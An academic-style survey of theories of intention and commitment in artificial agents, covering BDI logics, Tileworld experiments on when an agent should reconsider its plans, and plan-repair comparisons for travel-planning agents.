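One objection to Cohen and Levesque's theory is that it implies agents can get what they want without doing anything. The theory assumes that no agent pursues a goal forever, and that an agent may drop a persistent goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that it should snow in Cairo, never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is always right when it believes that it has snowed there. The agent must eventually drop the goal, so it must come to believe that it has snowed in Cairo. Since the agent is right whenever it believes this, the theory guarantees that it will snow there, whether or not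 the agent does anything to cause it.

Another objection is that the theory implies an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal is not yet true. An agent that has just rung an alarm believes it has done so, and therefore cannot have a persistent goal of having just rung it.

The definition also prevents an agent from working on two tasks at once unless it knows in advance how it will combine them. Suppose a courier robot loads one parcel for the second floor and one for the fourth, and decides which to deliver first only when it is in the lift. To fulfil either intention, it must have believed just before loading that it was about to carry out that whole delivery, step by step. It had no such belief, so under the definition it fulfils neither intention, even though it delivers both parcels.

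Creel and colleagues respond by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. An agent weakly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it with a particular outcome. It strongly intends the action if it also believes that it is about to act and that the outcome will follow. The courier can have two weak intentions while it loads, and form a strong one when it chooses a floor. An agent can ring an alarm twice if it expects a different outcome each time, such as warning the people within earshot now rather than those who were there a second ago.

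Creel and colleagues answer the first objection by assuming that agents do not put things off forever. An agent that keeps a persistent goal, and never comes to think it impossible, must at some point form a strong intention to achieve it. This rules out, by stipulation, goals that come true while the agent merely waits, so a programmer would still have to work out what makes an agent get started. The amendment also allows intentions to be fulfilled by accident again, since they acknowledge that Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention when he accidentally runs over his uncle.

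The amended theory keeps the original conditions for dropping a goal, which Singh had already criticised on other grounds. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), Singh imagines that Joe intends to go to Mars and then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. It would be sensible for him to give up, but he has not reached Mars and does not believe that reaching it is impossible. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop an intention when its reason for having it no longer holds, but Joe still has his reason, which is that he wants to be in the history books.

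Singh objects to the remedy of letting agents drop an intention once it stops being worthwhile, because it makes intentions redundant. If an agent calculates at every moment whether its intention is still its best option, that calculation determines what it does, and the intention adds nothing. The rule would also bring back the constant deliberation that intentions are supposed to prevent.

Singh's alternative treats commitment as a budget of effort. When an agent adopts an intention, it decides how much effort the intention is worth and commits that much. It reconsiders only when it has used well over that amount or has no easy and safe means left. Joe could then give up, because the only way to Mars has turned out to be too unpleasant. Singh's approach implies that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. But if Joe learned that no history book would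 mention him, this rule alone would not prompt him to reconsider until he had used up his budget.

In a later book chapter, *Intentions*, Singh argues that persistence comes from the rules by which an agent updates its intentions, not from the meaning of "intention". Singh doubts that any purely qualitative rule can determine how long an agent should persist, because the answer depends on costs and benefits. On this view, Cohen and Levesque included persistence in the definition of intention when it belongs in the design of a particular agent.

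### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, also keep the update rule separate. They treat intentions as basic, on a par with beliefs and goals, which lets them combine the same notion of intention with different rules for keeping one. In each of their three strategies, an agent that intends p goes on intending it until some condition holds:

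- A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes p.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes p or no longer believes that p is possible.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes p or no longer has p as a goal.

Suppose a robot intends to deliver a parcel to an office. Assume also that an open-minded robot removes a delivery from its goals when the customer cancels. The strategies then apply to the delivery as follows.

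| What happens on the way | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lift breaks down, but there is a ramp | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| The customer cancels the order | keeps | keeps | drops |
| The parcel falls into a shredder | keeps | drops | drops |
| A faulty sensor convinces the robot that it has delivered the parcel | drops | drops | drops |
| The robot delivers the parcel and knows it | drops | drops | drops |

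The open-minded robot gives up on the shredded parcel because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent only goals it believes it can achieve. All three strategies depend on what the robot believes, so a false belief can end even a blind commitment, as in the sensor case.

In Rao and Georgeff's system, a blindly committed robot that intends to deliver the shredded parcel must eventually believe that it has done so. An agent can intend only what it believes possible, so the robot must keep believing that it can deliver the parcel for as long as it intends to. Another axiom requires every intention to end eventually, and under blind commitment this one can end only when the robot believes that it has succeeded.

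Rao and Georgeff prove this for all blindly committed agents, and remark that it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a more useful result, that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends to do and keeps its beliefs along the way. But they expect agents to keep their beliefs in this way only in a world without surprises.

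Open-minded commitment is only as stable as the agent's goals, and it does not specify when an agent should drop a goal. A robot that rewrote its goals after every message would count as open-minded, but its intentions would hardly resist reconsideration. None of the strategies accounts for the computation that deliberation uses, or specifies how often the agent should check whether its condition for dropping an intention holds.

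Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed strategy, in which an agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Read literally, this would have the robot drop the delivery when the customer cancels but drive to the office anyway, because it can still get there. This would violate Singh's principle that an agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends.

### The filling and the pain

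Someone who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that fillings always hurt, does not intend to be in pain. If an agent built like IRMA stored the pain as an intention, its means-end reasoner would look for ways of getting hurt, and its filter would reject an anaesthetic because it conflicts with the plan. The side-effect problem is the difficulty of keeping foreseen effects out of an agent's intentions.

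Logics of intention have trouble separating what an agent intends from the side effects it expects, because of how they represent the mind. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and its goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it has chosen. Cohen and Levesque require the agent to choose only from worlds it considers possible. If a patient believes that fillings hurt, they hurt in every world the patient can choose, so choosing the filling means choosing the pain as well. The definition of a persistent goal keeps many such effects from becoming intentions, but Creel and colleagues admit that it does so "for the wrong reasons" and that some of the problem remains.

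Rao and Georgeff loosen the requirement. In their system, a world is a tree of possible futures. Each world that the agent considers possible must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same tree, perhaps with some branches removed. But the agent may also have goal worlds that match nothing it considers possible. Suppose the patient considers only one world possible, and in it the filling hurts. The goal world corresponding to it contains both the filling and the pain. A second goal world contains the filling without the pain. Only the filling occurs in both, so only the filling is a goal. Intentions are related to goals in the same way, so the patient can intend the filling without intending the pain.

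This gives the right answer about pain but the wrong one about means. Suppose the patient also believes that a filling always requires a trip to the dentist. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows a goal world with a filling and no trip, so the patient may intend the filling without intending to go. *Intentions* holds that the two cases differ, because a rational agent should intend the steps it believes necessary but need not intend side effects. To tell the trip from the pain, an agent needs to represent which events are means to which others, as IRMA does when it stores a sub-plan under the end it serves.

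### BDI agents with learned parts

In most belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems, the agent only chooses among plans fixed in advance, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025). The survey covers research that replaces parts of these agents with trained components, and it groups the work by whether the component serves beliefs, desires, intentions or actions.

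Learned components are most obviously useful for perception, which is hard to program with explicit rules. A neural network can turn a camera image into the belief that a corridor is blocked. A language model can work with beliefs stored as ordinary text, and reinforcement learning can supply plans. Agiollo and Omicini also describe a proposal by Ricci and colleagues to use generative AI in managing an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions.

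Researchers have also applied learning to intentions, but this does not necessarily teach an agent how committed to be. For Agiollo and Omicini, an intention is a desire that the agent has adopted for active pursuit, usually by selecting a plan. A filtering function selects desires that are realistic and achievable. Unlike IRMA's filter, which passes options on to deliberation, this function chooses the intentions itself. A network trained to do this filtering learns which desires to commit to, which is different from learning when to give up an intention.

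Agiollo and Omicini describe a loop that runs from perception through beliefs, desires and intentions to action, with no separate step for deciding whether to reconsider an intention. A designer who wants that step has to add it, either as a hand-written rule such as single-minded commitment or as another trained component. An agent could therefore learn its beliefs, goals and plans while one line of hand-written code determines how long it keeps them.

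The survey also includes agents not designed as BDI agents, if their parts correspond to those of the BDI model. For example, Agiollo and Omicini count a language-model agent's written description of the world as its beliefs. Matching parts this way is reasonable for beliefs but riskier for intentions, because a stored plan that the agent rewrites at every step would look the same in a diagram as one it keeps. Experiments are needed to find out whether the plans that language-model agents write constrain what they do later.

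### What building in a plan state settles

Rao and Georgeff (1995) call beliefs, desires and intentions critical for good performance when an agent has limited resources for deliberation. The architectures alone do not establish this. IRMA shows that an agent can be designed around states that pose problems for it to solve, filter its options and resist reconsideration. But because its designers chose to include those states, their presence is not evidence that an agent without them would do worse.

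Agiollo and Omicini worry that researchers will stop using concepts such as belief and intention once trained models perform well without them. They think designers need these concepts to build agents properly, and they cite earlier claims that BDI agents are easier to understand and verify. These qualities benefit the people who build and check an agent, but they are not evidence that the agent itself performs better.

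*Intentions* also separates having intentions from storing plans. Singh thinks a general theory of intentions should also cover agents that mostly react to their surroundings, and attributes intentions to an agent based on the strategy it follows. An agent could then have intentions in Singh's sense without storing plans as IRMA does.

The architectures support the claim that an agent needs a store of adopted plans if it has a compatibility filter, because the filter checks new options against those plans. Whether the agent needs the filter depends on how much computation deliberation takes and how quickly the agent's world changes. Designers can find out by running agents with different reconsideration rules in the same world and comparing their scores.

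## Rules for when an agent should reconsider

Researchers have mostly tested reconsideration rules in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by filling holes. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, used it to evaluate agents modeled on IRMA. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and must push a tile onto every square of a hole to score that hole's points. Obstacles block some squares. Holes appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses, so a hole may be gone by the time the agent gets there. The grid is an abstract version of the problem a robot faces when delivering messages to people around an office.

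### A threshold on the score

A Tileworld agent has to decide which hole to fill and which tiles to use. The simplest way to deliberate is to pick the hole with the highest score. Pollack and Ringuette also describe a better way, which estimates how many points a hole would bring in for each step of work. They call this the hole's likely value:

LV(h) = score(h) / [ dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ) ]

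Here dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum runs over the tiles needed to fill it. Each tile's distance counts twice because the agent has to go out to the tile and push it back. Suppose a hole is worth 6 points and is 4 steps from the agent, and the two tiles it needs are 2 and 3 steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 6 / (4 + 4 + 6), or about 0.43 points per step.

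Once the agent has chosen a hole, the filter blocks all the others. Pollack and Ringuette's override lets a new hole through to deliberation if

score(new hole) − score(current hole) > v,

where v is a number that the experimenter sets. A high v makes the agent very committed. If v is negative, even some holes with lower scores get through, and if it is minus infinity, the agent deliberates about everything.

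The test is a single subtraction, but it can easily give the wrong result. Suppose v is 2 and the agent is working on the 6-point hole. A 9-point hole appears 10 steps away, and the three tiles it needs are 4, 5 and 6 steps from it. The override lets it through because 9 is more than 2 above 6. The agent then deliberates and rejects it, because its likely value is only 9/40, or about 0.23. Next, a 4-point hole appears one step away, with the only tile it needs beside it. Its likely value is 4/3, three times that of the current hole, but the override blocks it because its score is lower. A v of −3 would let it through, along with many holes that are not worth considering.

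### Bold and cautious agents

An even simpler rule depends only on how much time has passed. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared agents that differed in how long they kept to a plan before deliberating again. Cautious agents deliberate at every step, bold agents deliberate only after finishing their current plan, and agents in between deliberate after a fixed number of steps. (Cariani prefers to call bold agents "stubborn", since one might think it bolder to keep changing one's plans.) Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents do better when the world changes slowly and cautious agents do better when it changes very fast.

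Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge ran a similar comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* and reported where the ranking reverses. They used a simplified Tileworld of 20 × 20 squares, with no tiles or obstacles. The agent can move diagonally and fills a hole just by reaching it. It always heads for the nearest hole, and every hole is worth 10 points. For each setting, they ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured the agent's effectiveness, which is its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

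They varied two things. One was the planning cost, the number of time steps the agent needs to form a plan, which was 0, 1, 2 or 4. The other was dynamism, which is how fast the world runs compared with the agent. At a dynamism of 10, the world moves on by ten ticks for each of the agent's moves. Holes last between 240 and 960 ticks, and a new one appears every 60 to 240 ticks, so one can work out how the world looks to the agent:

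| Dynamism | How long a hole lasts, in moves | Time between new holes, in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 to 960 | 60 to 240 |
| 10 | 24 to 96 | 6 to 24 |
| 28 | 9 to 34 | 2 to 9 |
| 80 | 3 to 12 | 1 to 3 |

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent did better after that. The table suggests why. Two random squares on this grid are about nine moves apart on average. At a dynamism of 28, some holes last only about that long, and several new ones may appear while the agent is on its way. A bold agent keeps walking to a hole that has disappeared and ignores new ones nearby.

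The bold agent does better in slow worlds even though planning is free, and the reason is less obvious. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan if the world is unlikely to change, but this explains only why deliberating would be useless, not why it would do harm. Deliberating may do harm because the agent always picks the nearest hole, regardless of how long the hole has been there. Suppose the agent is three steps from an old hole when a new one appears two steps behind the agent. A cautious agent turns back, and by the time it has filled the new hole, the old one may have gone. A bold agent fills the old hole first and probably still has time for the new one. If this is right, commitment can keep an agent from making short-sighted choices, as well as save it time.

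When planning takes time, cautious agents do worst. Suppose making a plan takes four time steps and the agent is ten moves from a hole. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 time steps. An agent that replans after every five moves arrives after 18. A cautious agent plans before every move and takes 50, by which time the hole may well have disappeared. The agent that replans every five moves arrives only four steps later than the bold one, and it never makes more than five moves towards a hole that no longer exists.

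### Commitment with an override

Bold and cautious agents do not use a filter override, so these results do not show how well IRMA's design works. Pollack tested that separately. The original Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about, because its only goal was to fill holes and it got the same score however it filled them. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a richer version. Tiles and holes have shapes, and the agent earns more points if they match. The agent carries tiles instead of pushing them, but carrying more burns fuel faster, and it has to go and refuel. It can also earn points by building stockpiles of tiles in particular places.

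The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan. More committed agents tended to do better, up to a point beyond which extra commitment made no difference.

The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at all 11 rates of change. The statistical evidence for a difference was strongest at 20 on Pollack's scale of dynamism, which ran from 1 (slowest) to 60 (fastest). The difference was not significant at either end of the scale. In the slowest world, scores varied a great deal because the agents could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything.

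Pollack explains the rise and fall in the benefit of commitment by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so filtering saves little. As the world gets faster, there are more options to filter out and less time to think about them, so filtering saves more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it filters out matters more. Above a certain speed, the second effect grows faster than the first, and the benefit of commitment shrinks.

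Unlike the bold agent, Pollack's most committed agent never fell behind. The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but their results are compatible. The bold agent fell behind when planning took no time, whereas Pollack's agents had to stop acting to deliberate. Pollack's most committed agent also occasionally reconsidered a plan it was carrying out, which the bold agent never did.

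### Deliberating as one of the agent's actions

A designer who has to choose a level of commitment in advance may not know how fast the agent's world will change, so Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent that sets its own level while it runs. They treat reconsideration as metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and use a model that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991.

In that model, deliberating is one of the actions an agent can choose. At any moment the agent has a default action, such as the next step of its plan. It can take that action now, or it can first deliberate, which may replace the default with something better. The value of a deliberation d is

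value(d) = benefit(d) − TC(|d|),

where benefit(d) is how much better the resulting action would be than the default, and TC(|d|) is what the agent loses by spending that long on it. The agent deliberates as long as some deliberation has a positive value, and otherwise takes the default action.

An agent cannot know exactly how much deliberation will help until it has deliberated, so it has to estimate the benefit from what it knows about how its world tends to change. Russell and Wefald also simplify the problem by assuming that the agent considers only one step of deliberation at a time and values each step as if it were going to act immediately afterwards. This can make the agent undervalue deliberation that helps only after several steps. Schut and Wooldridge simplify further by giving the agent only one kind of deliberation, reconsidering its intentions. They say that the agent would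 ideally reconsider its intentions only when doing so would lead it to change them.

Their rule for Tileworld is short. The agent keeps its plan if

distance to the intended hole < average distance / number of new holes,

and otherwise reconsiders. The average distance is from the agent to every square on the grid. The number of new holes is an estimate of how many have appeared since the agent last deliberated, based on the rate at which holes usually appear. The agent does not use the positions of the new holes. Pollack and Ringuette's score threshold would be useless here, because no hole is worth more than any other.

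Suppose the average distance is 10 and the intended hole is 4 steps away. If two new holes have appeared, the right-hand side is 10/2 = 5, which is more than 4, so the agent keeps its plan. If four have appeared, it is 10/4 = 2.5, which is less than 4, so the agent reconsiders. The rule makes the agent more committed as it gets closer to the hole. At 2 steps away, the agent reconsiders only if at least five new holes have appeared.

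The right-hand side roughly estimates the distance to the nearest new hole, but the estimate is too low. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a 31 × 31 grid, where the average distance is about 10, and its current hole is 4 steps away. If four new holes appear at random, the nearest will be about 6 steps away on average, and there is only about a one-in-five chance that any is closer than the current hole. The agent reconsiders anyway. This is sensible if deliberating takes no time, because even a small chance of finding a nearer hole justifies checking. It is not sensible if deliberating takes four time steps, since the agent could have reached its hole in that time.

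The rule treats these two situations the same because Schut and Wooldridge left planning time out of the model when they applied it to Tileworld. This affects their finding that the agent became less committed when planning took longer. They explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so it does better to replan sooner. But slower planning also makes each deliberation take longer, which is a reason to deliberate less often. A rule without a term for planning time can respond only to the first effect.

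When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outperformed both the bold and the cautious agent at every level of dynamism. As planning took longer, its lead over the bold agent shrank, and with a planning time of four steps the two were about equally effective. Schut and Wooldridge point out that the adaptive agent made far fewer moves for the same result, which is an advantage if moving uses fuel. Some of that saving may come from the agent standing still while it plans.

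Schut and Wooldridge also helped the agent by telling it how often holes appear, and this rate stayed the same throughout each run. They suggested that a later version could learn such facts by reinforcement learning. They used the same rule in a 2004 paper with Simon Parsons.

van Zee and Icard took up the idea in *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* (2015). They modelled Tileworld as a Markov decision process and gave the agent several metareasoning strategies to choose from. In a model of this kind, if the grid is small enough, a researcher can compute the best possible policy and see how far each strategy falls short of it. A comparison between bold and cautious agents shows only which of the two is better.

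### Cariani's objections

Cariani argues that the existing rules are either too closely tied to Tileworld or need too much computation. The score threshold has the first problem. For example, an agent trying to reach 100 points as soon as possible might have 99 points and be heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears nearby. Filling the new hole would let it finish sooner, but a rule that compares scores will never trigger reconsideration in this case. Even an agent that just wants a high score might do better to make a short detour and fill both holes.

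Clock-based rules avoid this problem, but they ignore what has happened. An agent heading for a 7-point hole has no reason to reconsider when a 2-point hole appears, but it may have one when a 9-point hole appears. An agent that deliberates every ten steps treats the two cases alike. Cariani accepts that Kinny and Georgeff's simulations support some important intuitions about reconsideration, but expects a good override to do strictly better than any timer.

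A more general version of the score threshold would have the agent reconsider whenever an alternative is sufficiently more desirable overall than its current plan. This would handle the agent with 99 points, but the override would take nearly as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid, because deliberation is roughly a comparison of how desirable the options are. An agent also usually can't just look up how desirable an option is. In Tileworld, it can see a hole's score at once, but to work out how much it wants to fill that hole, it has to combine the score with several distances and its wider aims.

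Cariani has two complaints about Schut and Wooldridge's rule. One is that its choice of factors is somewhat arbitrary. The number of new holes matters, but so do their scores and positions, and no fixed formula will suit an agent with different aims. Leaving out the scores did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, since all the holes were worth the same. The complaint is fairer if one takes the formula as a general measure of the value of deliberating.

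Cariani also objects that the rule is not really metareasoning, because the agent compares two numbers about its surroundings, much as a thermostat compares two temperatures. The rule is metareasoning in the broad sense that it controls when the agent reasons, but in that sense a timer is too, and the term explains very little. Cariani prefers Bratman's view that people usually reconsider, or don't, out of habit, without deliberating about whether to.

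Cariani is probably right that the agent doesn't reason about its own reasoning. But Russell and Wefald's model can still be useful to the designer, because it specifies what a quick test ought to approximate. Comparing the Tileworld rule with the model, for example, shows that the rule should have accounted for the time deliberation takes.

### One cheap feature at a time

Cariani's own proposal starts from the factors that make an option more or less desirable, which he calls its determinants. In Tileworld they include the hole's score and its distance from the agent. Some determinants take a lot of work to find out, but an agent can read others off at almost no cost, or at least estimate them reliably. Cariani calls these the known determinants, and his override uses only them. It lets a new option through to deliberation if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

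dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ.

Each determinant has its own threshold τᵢ, so the agent can be quick to react to a higher score and slow to react to a shorter distance. For distance, a higher dᵢ has to mean a closer hole.

Suppose an agent deliberates between a 2-point hole 4 squares away and a 5-point hole 6 squares away, and chooses the 5-point hole. Then a 7-point hole appears. The new hole is worth 2 points more, so the agent reconsiders only if its threshold for scores is below 2. If it reconsiders, it weighs distance as well as score. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which score is the only known determinant.

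The formula compares a new option only with the agent's current answer to the same question, in this case, which hole to fill next. Without this restriction, an agent might reopen its choice of hotel because a restaurant has better reviews than the hotel. If the plan does not yet answer the question, the override does nothing. Cariani thinks ordinary deliberation should raise new questions when they become relevant.

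Determinants that the agent cannot easily find out have no effect on whether it reconsiders. In a version of Tileworld where an agent could see a hole's score only from within five steps, a hole worth 50 points could appear six steps away without making the agent reconsider, unless the hole crossed the threshold for distance. Cariani accepts this because an agent that investigated every such possibility would get little benefit from having settled on a plan.

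An agent's designer may not know what the determinants are, particularly if the agent learned its preferences in training. Cariani suggests that the agent could then use one function to evaluate options when it deliberates and a rough model of that function for the override. He takes the idea from research on explainable AI, where one program gives an approximate account of which factors influence another. Critics object that such accounts can be misleading. An inaccurate model would do less damage here, since it affects only the timing of deliberation, though a model that left out an important factor could prevent the agent from reconsidering a plan for a long time.

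The proposal has trouble when a new option is slightly better in many ways. Suppose an agent is working on a hole that needs two tiles, and another such hole appears:

| Feature | Current hole | New hole | Improvement | Reconsider if the improvement is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from the agent | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from the hole to its first tile | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
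| Distance from the hole to its second tile | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

No improvement crosses the agent's threshold, so it carries on. But the current hole's likely value is 5/18, or 0.28, and the new hole's is 7/12, or 0.58. If the agent had deliberated, it would have found an option more than twice as good.

Lowering all the thresholds would catch this case but cause more false alarms, which become more common as the number of determinants grows. Suppose a new option is worse than the current plan overall, but has a 5 per cent chance of crossing each threshold. The agent would deliberate needlessly 5 per cent of the time with one determinant, and about 40 per cent of the time with ten independent determinants.

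Another solution is to add a determinant that combines the others. The agent could divide each improvement by its threshold, add up the results, and reconsider if the total is more than, say, 3. In the table the total is 4, so the agent would reconsider. Cariani's definition seems to allow this, since the sum takes little computation. He uses a similar device for an agent that has 99 points, wants exactly 100, and is heading for a 3-point hole when a closer 1-point hole appears. He says that reaching 100 points can count as a separate determinant if the new hole crosses neither the score threshold nor the distance threshold.

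However, the more determinants the designer combines, the closer the rule comes to the comparison of overall desirability that Cariani rejected. The rule also becomes harder to test, because after any failure someone can add a determinant that would have prevented it. For a fair test, the designer would have to fix the determinants and thresholds before seeing the cases.

An override also has to respond when the current plan gets worse, and Cariani's formula does this to some extent. If the current hole's score falls from 7 to 2, a 5-point hole that the agent had ignored is now 3 points better. But if the current hole vanishes when the only alternative is worth 1 point, the improvement may be too small to cross the threshold, and the agent needs another way to detect that its plan is pointless. Schut and Wooldridge mention a method by Veloso and colleagues (1998) in which the agent monitors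 the features of the world that its plan depends on and treats a change in any of them as a reason to replan. Simari and Parsons describe a related signal, which occurs when the agent reaches a state it did not expect under its plan. Both could run alongside Cariani's rule, because they monitor the plan itself rather than the alternatives to it.

Cariani thinks it urgent to compare the rule with its rivals, but he did not test it in simulation, and there seems to be no published test yet. Pollack's richer Tileworld would be a good place to start, because its options differ in several ways at once. A test could vary how long deliberation takes and count how often each rule makes the agent deliberate needlessly and how often it makes the agent miss a better option.

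### What a small grid can show

Pollack deliberately made Tileworld artificial because many things change at once in a realistic environment, and it is hard to tell which of them made an agent do better. In Tileworld, a researcher can change one thing, such as how often holes appear, and keep the rest fixed. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* calls Tileworld perhaps the most popular and adjustable of the standard test domains, but says it still has too few features that researchers can easily isolate and measure.

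Experiments of this kind are good at refuting general claims. For example, the slow worlds in which the bold agent won are a counterexample to the claim that an agent should always reconsider when doing so uses no resources. The experiments can also show which factors matter and the direction of their effects. Pollack expects that in other domains, too, the benefit of filtering will rise and then fall as the rate of change increases, but that the location of the peak will depend on how long deliberation takes and how much the agent loses when it misses an opportunity.

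How readily an agent should reconsider depends on how long opportunities last compared with how long the agent takes to reach them, so the dynamism values from Schut and Wooldridge's grid do not apply directly to other environments. If every hole in the grid lasted twice as long and new ones appeared half as often, the cautious agent would overtake the bold one at a dynamism of about 56 instead of 28. A designer could estimate this ratio for a delivery robot by recording how often people cancel or add requests during a typical trip.

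The results are harder to apply to agents in open environments, where nobody can list in advance the kinds of things that might happen. In Tileworld, the programmer knows that an agent's plan can become outdated only because holes appear or disappear, and writes the override accordingly. A software agent booking a business trip can easily recognise a cheaper flight as an alternative to the one it has chosen. An email saying that the meeting has moved to another city matters much more, but it is not an alternative flight. The agent has to understand that the email affects its plan before any threshold can apply, and this may take as much computation as deliberating. Cariani's restriction to options that answer the same question makes this harder, because the email does not answer the question of which flight to take.

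Tileworld also leaves out some of the drawbacks of changing a plan. An agent that turns away from a hole loses the steps it has taken, but it does not have to pay a cancellation fee or explain itself to anyone. Experiments without these drawbacks probably make frequent reconsideration look better than it would be for the agent booking the trip.

Researchers have begun to test agents in less artificial settings. Tewari cites a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which travel-planning agents had to adapt when parts of their plans became unavailable. No fixed method of revision was best in every condition, just as neither the bold nor the cautious agent did best at every speed. But these agents were responding to plans that had already failed. To test when an agent should reconsider a plan that still works, an experimenter could change prices and schedules at different rates during the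 task, add irrelevant messages, and penalize the agent for the time it spends deliberating about each one.

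## Keeping plans so that others can rely on them

An agent with unlimited computing power could reconsider everything at every step without losing time, so the argument from limited computation gives it no reason to keep its plans. The other main argument for plan states, which is about coordination, still applies. People and other agents act expecting the agent to do what it planned, and they lose something when it doesn't.

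Suppose a booking agent plans a business trip and the traveller approves it. A colleague arranges to meet her at the airport when her flight lands at 6 p.m., a second agent reserves a meeting room near her hotel, and the booking agent orders a taxi from the hotel to the office. The booking agent then finds a flight that is £10 cheaper and lands at 9 p.m., and switches to it. Finding the flight took no effort and the new itinerary looks slightly better, but the colleague waits three hours at the airport. An agent can also disrupt later steps in its own plan. If it moves the traveller to a different hotel, the taxi goes to the old one unless the agent changes that booking too.

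An observer may want to predict the agent's goal, its route to the goal, or whether it will drop the plan. The traveller's manager cares mainly that she attends the meeting on Tuesday. The colleague needs to know her route, including the flight, and the hotel mostly wants to know whether she will cancel. An agent that rebooks the flight every day but always gets her to the meeting would satisfy the manager and frustrate the colleague. An agent that keeps every booking until it suddenly cancels the whole trip would suit the colleague better up to the cancellation.

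### How much of a plan survives a revision

Researchers who study how revisions affect people relying on a route need to measure how much a plan has changed. One common measure, plan distance, counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If an agent replaces two of the ten actions in an itinerary, the plan distance is 4, because two actions were removed and two were added. This measure is crude because it ignores order. If the traveller visits the same two clients in the opposite order, the distance is zero, although both clients would notice the change.

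In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared replanning from scratch with repairing the old plan when circumstances change. Their repair program kept more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently. The gain in efficiency is compatible with Nebel and Koehler's theorems, which concern the worst case. Tewari quotes figures from one test, in which repair changed 8.9 per cent of the actions in the plan's first step and replanning changed 66.0 per cent. Changes to the first step probably do the most harm, because other people are most likely to have prepared for it already.

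According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Fox and colleagues borrowed the word "stability" from control theory to describe how close a new plan is to the old one. An intention's stability, by contrast, is its resistance to reconsideration. One agent could reconsider its plan every minute but only ever adjust a detail, while another could leave its plan alone for a month and then replace all of it. Someone relying on the plan might well prefer the first agent.

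Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, ran a similar comparison on travel itineraries. They gave three programs itineraries that a traveller had accepted, then made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. The replanning program used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, then built a new itinerary with a constraint solver, which searches for combinations that satisfy a set of rules. The hierarchical repair program, which used no language model, treated the itinerary as a tree of tasks and sub-tasks. It replaced a part of the tree that contained the failure, and tried a larger part if that did not work. The local editing program used a language model to add, replace or delete individual items.

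These are the results for hierarchical repair and for replanning with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the language model with which replanning did best:

| | Success rate | Average changes per successful repair | Share of the itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disruption, replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| One disruption, hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Two or three disruptions, replanning | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
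| Two or three disruptions, hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |

With one disruption, the success rates of replanning and hierarchical repair differed by only one case in 500, but replanning changed far more of the itinerary. Even on the 346 single disruptions that both repaired, replanning made 6.8 changes on average and hierarchical repair made one. Local editing kept about as much of the itinerary as hierarchical repair but failed more often. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction became unavailable at once, local editing repaired only 19 of 50 itineraries with Gemini.

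However, the replanning program had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so it may have changed much more than replanning requires. A program could search from scratch and still choose the valid itinerary closest to the one the traveller had accepted. Yuan and colleagues describe this as the ideal, but none of the programs they tested guarantees it. They also warn that the programs differed in several other ways, such as how many candidates they could consider, so the results do not isolate the effect of repairing rather than replanning.

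The experiment also tested whether the programs would report that no valid itinerary existed when that was the right response. This was so in 125 of the 500 single-disruption cases, because the traveller's requirements included a hotel that was no longer available. Hierarchical repair gave the right response every time. Replanning did so every time with Gemini, but in only 85 of the 125 cases with another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the colleague could not rely on that version to tell her when no itinerary would work.

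### Putting a price on changes

Tewari combines the quality of the new plan, the computation needed to find it and the losses to other people in one calculation. The model starts when something breaks a plan with n actions left. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of those actions that are broken or depend on a broken one. The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch or abandon the goal, with these payoffs:

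Repair: U_R(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n

Replan: U_P = V − c_P − σ δ_P n

Abandon: U_A = W

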